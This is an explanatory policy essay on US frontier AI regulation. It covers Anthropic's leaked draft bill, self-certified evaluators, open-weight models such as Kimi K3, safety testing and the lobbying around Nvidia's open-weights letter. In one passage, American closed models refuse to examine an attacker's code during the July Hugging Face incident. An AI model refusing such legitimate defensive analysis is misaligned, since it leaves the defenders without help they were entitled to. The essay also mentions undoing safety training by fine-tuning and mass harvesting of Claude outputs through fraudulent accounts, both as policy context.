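| Evaluators | Published standards and perhaps licences | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
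| Payment | Government or pooled funding suggested | The developer may pay |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including action by an agency or through a court | Only through a federal court, for an imminent risk |
| State laws | Congress overrides them only if it passes something at least as strong as the framework | Overrides the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

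The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking might do to the developer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

That is a serious flaw in a safety law and almost the opposite of a moat. If anyone can register as an evaluator and the government can rarely block a model, a newcomer will find an evaluator quickly and cheaply and will rarely have its model blocked. The draft fits the kind of regulatory capture that weakens rules, because it would have replaced state laws, which state legislators could strengthen, with a federal law that only Congress could change. Sacks attacked Anthropic for trying to regulate start-ups, but the wording gives more support to the safety advocates,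 who attacked the same text for protecting Anthropic from regulation.

Anthropic had its own reason to fear a strong power to block models. The government had already taken improvised action against its Fable 5 model, as Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz favours a formal power to take a model down first and argue afterwards, and thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of that. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a safeguard against abuse, but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He said the draft's definition of risk came from California law. Anthropic promised to revise the language on state laws after an angry response from safety advocates, according to Stanciuc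 (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

On 7 December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting the framework, and that his team had gone further than intended and written a complete document, which he had not read (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). He said its language on overriding state laws was too broad and that Anthropic's position had not changed. But in October a spokesperson had told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

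The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the company's lobbyists and its chief executive wanted different things, or neither had compared the draft closely with the framework. Either way, the published framework would have put heavier duties on Anthropic than the confidential draft did. The episode is a documented example of what Wei and colleagues heard in their interviews, that companies which support regulation in public tend to ask for less of it in private. Amodei said he would personally take part in lobbying on state and federal AI policy in the coming months.

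## Open-weight models and requirements they cannot meet

A developer with enough money can pay for any test or audit, but it cannot control a model after publishing the weights, however much it spends. Once someone downloads a copy, the developer cannot see how people use it, take it back or stop anyone from altering it. A law that required developers to do these things would exclude open-weight publishers of every size, while sellers of closed models could comply using systems they mostly already have.

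The problem became urgent on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. The model performed nearly as well as the best American models. Some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese models, and the American industry split over how to respond.

### Which duties a test can replace

Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a company running a model on its own servers sees new accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator could. Such monitoring is far from perfect. Anthropic has disclosed that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But a publisher of weights sees nothing when people run private copies.

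However, few people can run a private copy of the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Most users would go through a hosting company, which a law could require to monitor for misuse. Criminals with enough money could still rent machines and run the model themselves. Testing before release can at best show that a model gives too little dangerous help to need monitoring. It cannot replace monitoring, because it does not show who will misuse the model.

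A closed model is simple to withdraw. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). The publisher of an open-weight model can delete its download page and ask other sites to remove theirs, but copies already downloaded remain. Testing before release is a partial substitute for withdrawal because it can find some of the faults that would otherwise lead to a recall, but it will miss faults nobody thought to look for and abilities that appear only when users connect the model to better tools.

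A publisher can reduce this risk by offering a model on its own servers before releasing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 this way and planned to publish the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. Eleven days is too short to learn much about a model's dangers, but a rule could require a longer wait.

For safeguards, however, a test can fully replace the promise to keep them in place. Some safeguards are separate filters, which a user with the weights can leave out. Others consist of training the model to refuse, and the dispute over SB 1047 showed how little further training it takes to undo that. Evaluators can remove the safeguards and measure what the model does without them. If it still gives little dangerous help, it doesn't matter whether the safeguards last. The 2025 biology trial already used this approach, with the filters switched off.

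A publisher whose model failed such a test would have to remove the dangerous ability. Kimi K3 may have lacked such an ability by accident. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* collects reports from early users who found no visible safeguards but also found the model surprisingly weak at hacking. One user guessed that it had learned partly from Claude's answers, and that Claude refuses hacking tasks. The guess may be wrong, but it illustrates how refusing a task differs from being unable to do it.

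The last duty is to vouch for every modified copy of a model, including copies the developer does not control. SB 1047's shutdown duty avoided this problem by excluding those copies. No test can cover every possible modification, but a test can cover modifications up to a certain cost. For example, evaluators might spend $500,000 trying to train a dangerous ability into a model and report how far they got. The result would reveal little about what a group willing to spend $50 million could do, though a group that rich has options other than modifying the model.

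### The argument for a stricter test

Supporters of strict rules reply that open-weight publishers find these duties hard for the same reason that publishing weights is risky. A rule that burdens open models more may therefore reflect the danger and not a wish to protect anyone's sales. The argument runs as follows:

1. Any test will sometimes miss a dangerous ability.
2. The developer of a closed model can correct the mistake by blocking users, adding a filter or withdrawing the model.
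3. The publisher of an open-weight model can't, so the harm continues until society finds another defence.
4. The same mistake therefore does more damage, and a regulator that wanted equal safety from both would need stronger evidence before a release of weights.

Suppose a dangerous ability causes $1 billion of damage a year while anyone can use it, and the test misses it 5 percent of the time. If a closed developer fixes the problem after a month, the damage is about $83 million, so the expected loss is about $4.2 million. If an open-weight model causes damage at the same rate for three years, the expected loss is $150 million. To bring that down to $4.2 million, the test would have to miss the ability only 0.14 percent of the time.

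Supporters of open weights accept much of the premise. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter at the centre of the summer's dispute, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". It disputes the conclusion, arguing that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

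The July attack on Hugging Face supports both points. It came from OpenAI's closed models, and when Hugging Face tried to analyse it, American closed models refused to examine the attacker's code. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, reviewed more than 17,000 actions instead.

Amodei replied in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders, and gave biology as his example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even if all went well. The two examples are compatible, because a company can often repair software within days of learning about a flaw, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. The case for a stricter test is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

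The benefit of blocking a release also depends on which models are already available. If a model as capable as Kimi K3 is free to download, stopping an American company from publishing a weaker one prevents little harm and mainly helps sellers of closed models. The first release at a new level of danger needs the strictest test. A regulator would have to judge carefully whether later releases add to the danger, since every later publisher will claim that its model adds nothing new.

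Informed observers disagree about how close that level is. Mowshowitz estimated about a 10 percent chance that people would regret the release of Kimi K3, and about a 2 percent chance that it would prove a serious mistake. Interconnects argued that even publishing the far stronger Claude Mythos would have had fairly minor consequences, but expected that to change as models improved.

### A rule that follows the risk

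One way to find clauses that target a business model is to ask whether a harmless model could satisfy them. An open-weight model that knows nothing about viruses or hacking would still fail a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw its models. It would pass a rule that limits how much dangerous help a model can give. Each of the four duties has a version that depends more on danger:

| Duty that released weights cannot meet | Version that follows the risk | What it would miss |
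|---|---|---|
| Monitor all use | Whoever runs a dangerous model for others monitors that use | Private copies |
| Be able to withdraw the model | Offer a dangerous model only on controlled servers until testing is complete | Faults found after publication |
| Keep safeguards in place | Pass the test with removable safeguards taken out | Abilities that evaluators fail to bring out |
| Answer for every modified copy | Test modifications up to a stated cost | Attackers who spend more |

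The third version could apply to everyone. A regulator could require developers to test each model in the most dangerous state an outsider could put it in. Testers would try to trick a closed model's filters, but they would remove an open-weight model's filters. The open model would face a harder test without the law mentioning openness, and a publisher that invented a safeguard nobody could remove would get credit for it. Anthropic's post mentions research on modular training as one possible way to make released weights safer.

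This comes close to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's recommendation to regulate capability, risk and enforceable controls, not openness alone. Some publishers of highly capable models would still be unable to meet the standard, but they would fail because of what their models can do.

A mandatory delay would be simpler but would protect incumbents more. Interconnects calls the lag between closed and open models a natural safety buffer, and estimates that Kimi K3 cut it from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. A law requiring open models to wait at least nine months would give defenders longer to prepare, but it would also spare sellers of closed models from open-weight competition for that time at each new level of capability, even when the new abilities were harmless. A delay that ended when a model passed its tests would avoid that.

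Choosing whom to cover is just as difficult. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws should cover large developers, not particular models. That would exempt small open-weight publishers, but it would also exempt any dangerous models they published. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese laboratory's release. A strict test that applied only to American publishers would protect closed American models from American open ones but not from Chinese ones. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective.

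### Ball's prediction and Sacks's attack

The summer's dispute began on 17 July with a post by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House who had recently joined OpenAI. He praised Kimi K3 but called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they discourage investment in more advanced models. He also guessed that the administration would come to see regulatory risk as its best weapon against Chinese open models. Agencies could, for example, warn of possible hidden flaws. The warnings "needn't be that well justified", he wrote, and regulated companies would stop using the models even without a formal ban.

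David Sacks, then an adviser to the administration, attacked the post. Mowshowitz writes that Sacks presented it as a plan to lock in a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and calls this a disingenuous misreading. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) lists Sacks among the critics who saw a risk of regulatory capture in the two companies' warnings about open weights. Ball answered that several federal departments and Congress had already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI while the present administration was in office.

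Ball later explained that he had been describing what governments were likely to do, whether he liked it or not. He said he still stood by his 2024 essays arguing for American leadership in open-source AI. He had also written then that some future models might be too dangerous to publish. He now thought that point was approaching but had not arrived, and had said in the original post that he might be comfortable with open weights at Kimi K3's level. He concluded that, because of his new job, readers saw his posts as "a form of commercial speech".

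The explanation is believable because it matches what Ball wrote before OpenAI employed him. The prediction also held up well. Within days, Axios reported that officials had considered several measures of this kind, and one source described a push to publicise possible security flaws in Chinese models. But Ball went beyond prediction when he discussed in the post how much regulatory risk would be ideal, and OpenAI would gain from the result. Even Mowshowitz, who defends him, read the post partly as a hint about how to proceed.

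Sacks had better grounds for objecting to the policy than to the person. A vague official warning sets no test to pass, so it is another requirement that no publisher can meet. It could also do a lot of damage, because banks could drop Chinese models the way websites dropped small vendors when enforcement of the GDPR began, before regulators had fined anyone.

### Who signed Nvidia's letter

The letter appeared on 24 July, four days after reports that the administration was reviving plans for a ban. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it, although *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) says Microsoft had shepherded it. It asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, and pay for shared data and tests. It also defends distillation (training one model on another's output) but accepts that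 the law should deal with unlawful copying.

The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. That slightly understates Microsoft's interests, because it is an investor in OpenAI and asked for licensing in 2023.

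Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money often predicts its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, whoever trained them. Cloud companies can rent out computers to run the models, and software companies want cheap models to build on. The letter's supporters therefore had commercial motives as clear as those of the companies they opposed. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) calls the whole debate extremely opportunistic.

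OpenAI and Google were missing at first but signed over the following weekend. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) counts more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX. OpenAI's signature looked like a reversal, because Axios had reported on 22 July that the company and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI also publishes an open-weight model, and its spokesperson had said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness".

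Signing the letter committed OpenAI and Google to very little. The letter opposes banning open weights but does not say whether mandatory testing would count as a premature restriction, so a company could sign it and still support a testing law that few open-weight publishers could meet.

### Anthropic's absence and Techdirt's criticism

Anthropic never signed the letter. In his post, Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with much of the letter, including its argument about competition, but not with its claims about safety. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop hostile governments or criminals. He conceded that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competitors, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

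Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic had already called for mandatory testing of leading models in its June framework. Amodei added that testing should determine whether open models pose more risk, and that less capable models from start-ups and universities should be exempt.

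Techdirt (2026), a technology blog, replied that Anthropic opposed a ban while asking the government to remove the conditions that make good open models possible. It objected mainly to a crackdown on distillation, arguing that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. It also warned that mandatory testing could become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies could manage, and so "create its own moat".

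The argument about distillation is only partly right. Amodei offered testing as an answer to misuse, but he wanted action on distillation mainly to keep authoritarian governments from catching up, and no release test would do that. Techdirt is right that Anthropic has a direct commercial interest, because Claude is one of the models that competitors copy. The White House said it had information that Moonshot distilled Fable on an industrial scale, but Interconnects judged that distillation explained at most a small part of Kimi K3's ability. If Interconnects is right, a crackdown would do less for Anthropic's sales and for national security than both sides assume.

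Techdirt's worry about testing is weaker for a company like Moonshot than for a small publisher, since a developer that can train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters can afford a $3.5 million testing programme. The standard for passing matters more. Amodei's post does not specify whether evaluators would remove an open model's safeguards before testing it, or whether a publisher would have to show that it could withdraw the model. Removing the safeguards would make the test reflect the risk, since users can remove them too. Requiring publishers to be able to withdraw a model would effectively ban open-weight releases, because publishers cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

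### What cheap open models cost their closed rivals

Testing fees are small compared with what incumbents could gain if open-weight competitors disappeared. Interconnects argues that strong open models greatly reduce the profit margins closed laboratories can hope for, which leaves those laboratories less money to invest and lowers their valuations. Fortune (2026) reported that Kimi K3's release rattled investors.

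The price difference is smaller than the headlines suggested. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Kimi K3 as approaching the performance of American models "at a fraction of the cost". But one customer quoted by Mowshowitz was disappointed by a price of $3 per million input tokens, having hoped for less than $2. Another found that the model did web-design tasks for about half the cost of Claude Opus, but more slowly. On a set of word puzzles, it cost more to run than Fable. Semafor explains that the model uses far more tokens than its American counterparts. If a model charges half as much per token but needs 1.8 times as many, the customer saves only 10 percent.

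Even a modest saving from using an open model can limit what a closed developer charges. Suppose the developer spends $4 on computing for a task and charges $10. A hosting company offers an open model that does the task for $5, and customers would pay $3 extra for the closed model's better work. The closed developer can then charge no more than $8, so its margin falls from $6 to $4. On a billion tasks a year, it would lose $2 billion, more than 500 times the price of the full testing programme. If a rule removed the open model, the developer could charge $10 again. Hosting companies would only have to stop offering the model; no competitor would have to go out of business.

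So far the pressure seems strongest on routine work. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* describes businesses "stung by high token costs" looking at open models, and Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. But Axios found that Anthropic's business customers were still paying premium prices in July, and that the company was preparing a stock offering that could value it above the $965 billion it reached in May.

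### What Washington considered and chose

Most of the government's options for acting against Chinese models would have restricted law-abiding users more than dangerous ones. Stout explains that putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List limits what Americans can sell to it but does not stop them from downloading a file it has published. An emergency order against the file itself would face a legal exemption for informational materials, which courts used to block parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions. Officials would therefore have to target hosting companies, contracts and other services.

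According to an Axios report quoted by Interconnects, the White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accept liability for a breach. No host can guarantee the security of any model, so the order would have moved an impossible duty from the publisher to the host, with much the same effect as a ban. Stout concludes that banning open-weight models would give a small group of American firms "a legally protected moat", and Amodei agrees at least about the competitive effect.

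In August 2026 the administration left open-weight models out of its voluntary tests. Closed developers therefore took on testing work that their open-weight competitors did not, which is the reverse of the moat accusation. The exclusion also left a safety gap, because nobody can undo a release of weights. Testing these models is possible, as the federal standards agency NIST has already carried out a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, according to Just Security, which proposes that Chinese and American models pass the same assessments before entering the American market. Being left out could hurt responsible publishers too, since they lose a chance to show wary customers an official result.

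House committee chairs took a harder line in a November report that urged limits on Chinese models in federal work. Such limits depend on where a model came from, so Moonshot could not escape them by passing a test. The security argument for this is reasonable in a weapons programme, where a hidden flaw could be disastrous and hard to find, but weaker for a contractor that uses a Chinese model to summarise meeting notes. A small supplier would also need to know whether an American model built from Chinese weights counted as Chinese. If it had to switch to a closed American model to be sure of complying, OpenAI or Anthropic would gain a customer. If good American open models were available, much of that advantage would go to their publishers and hosts instead.
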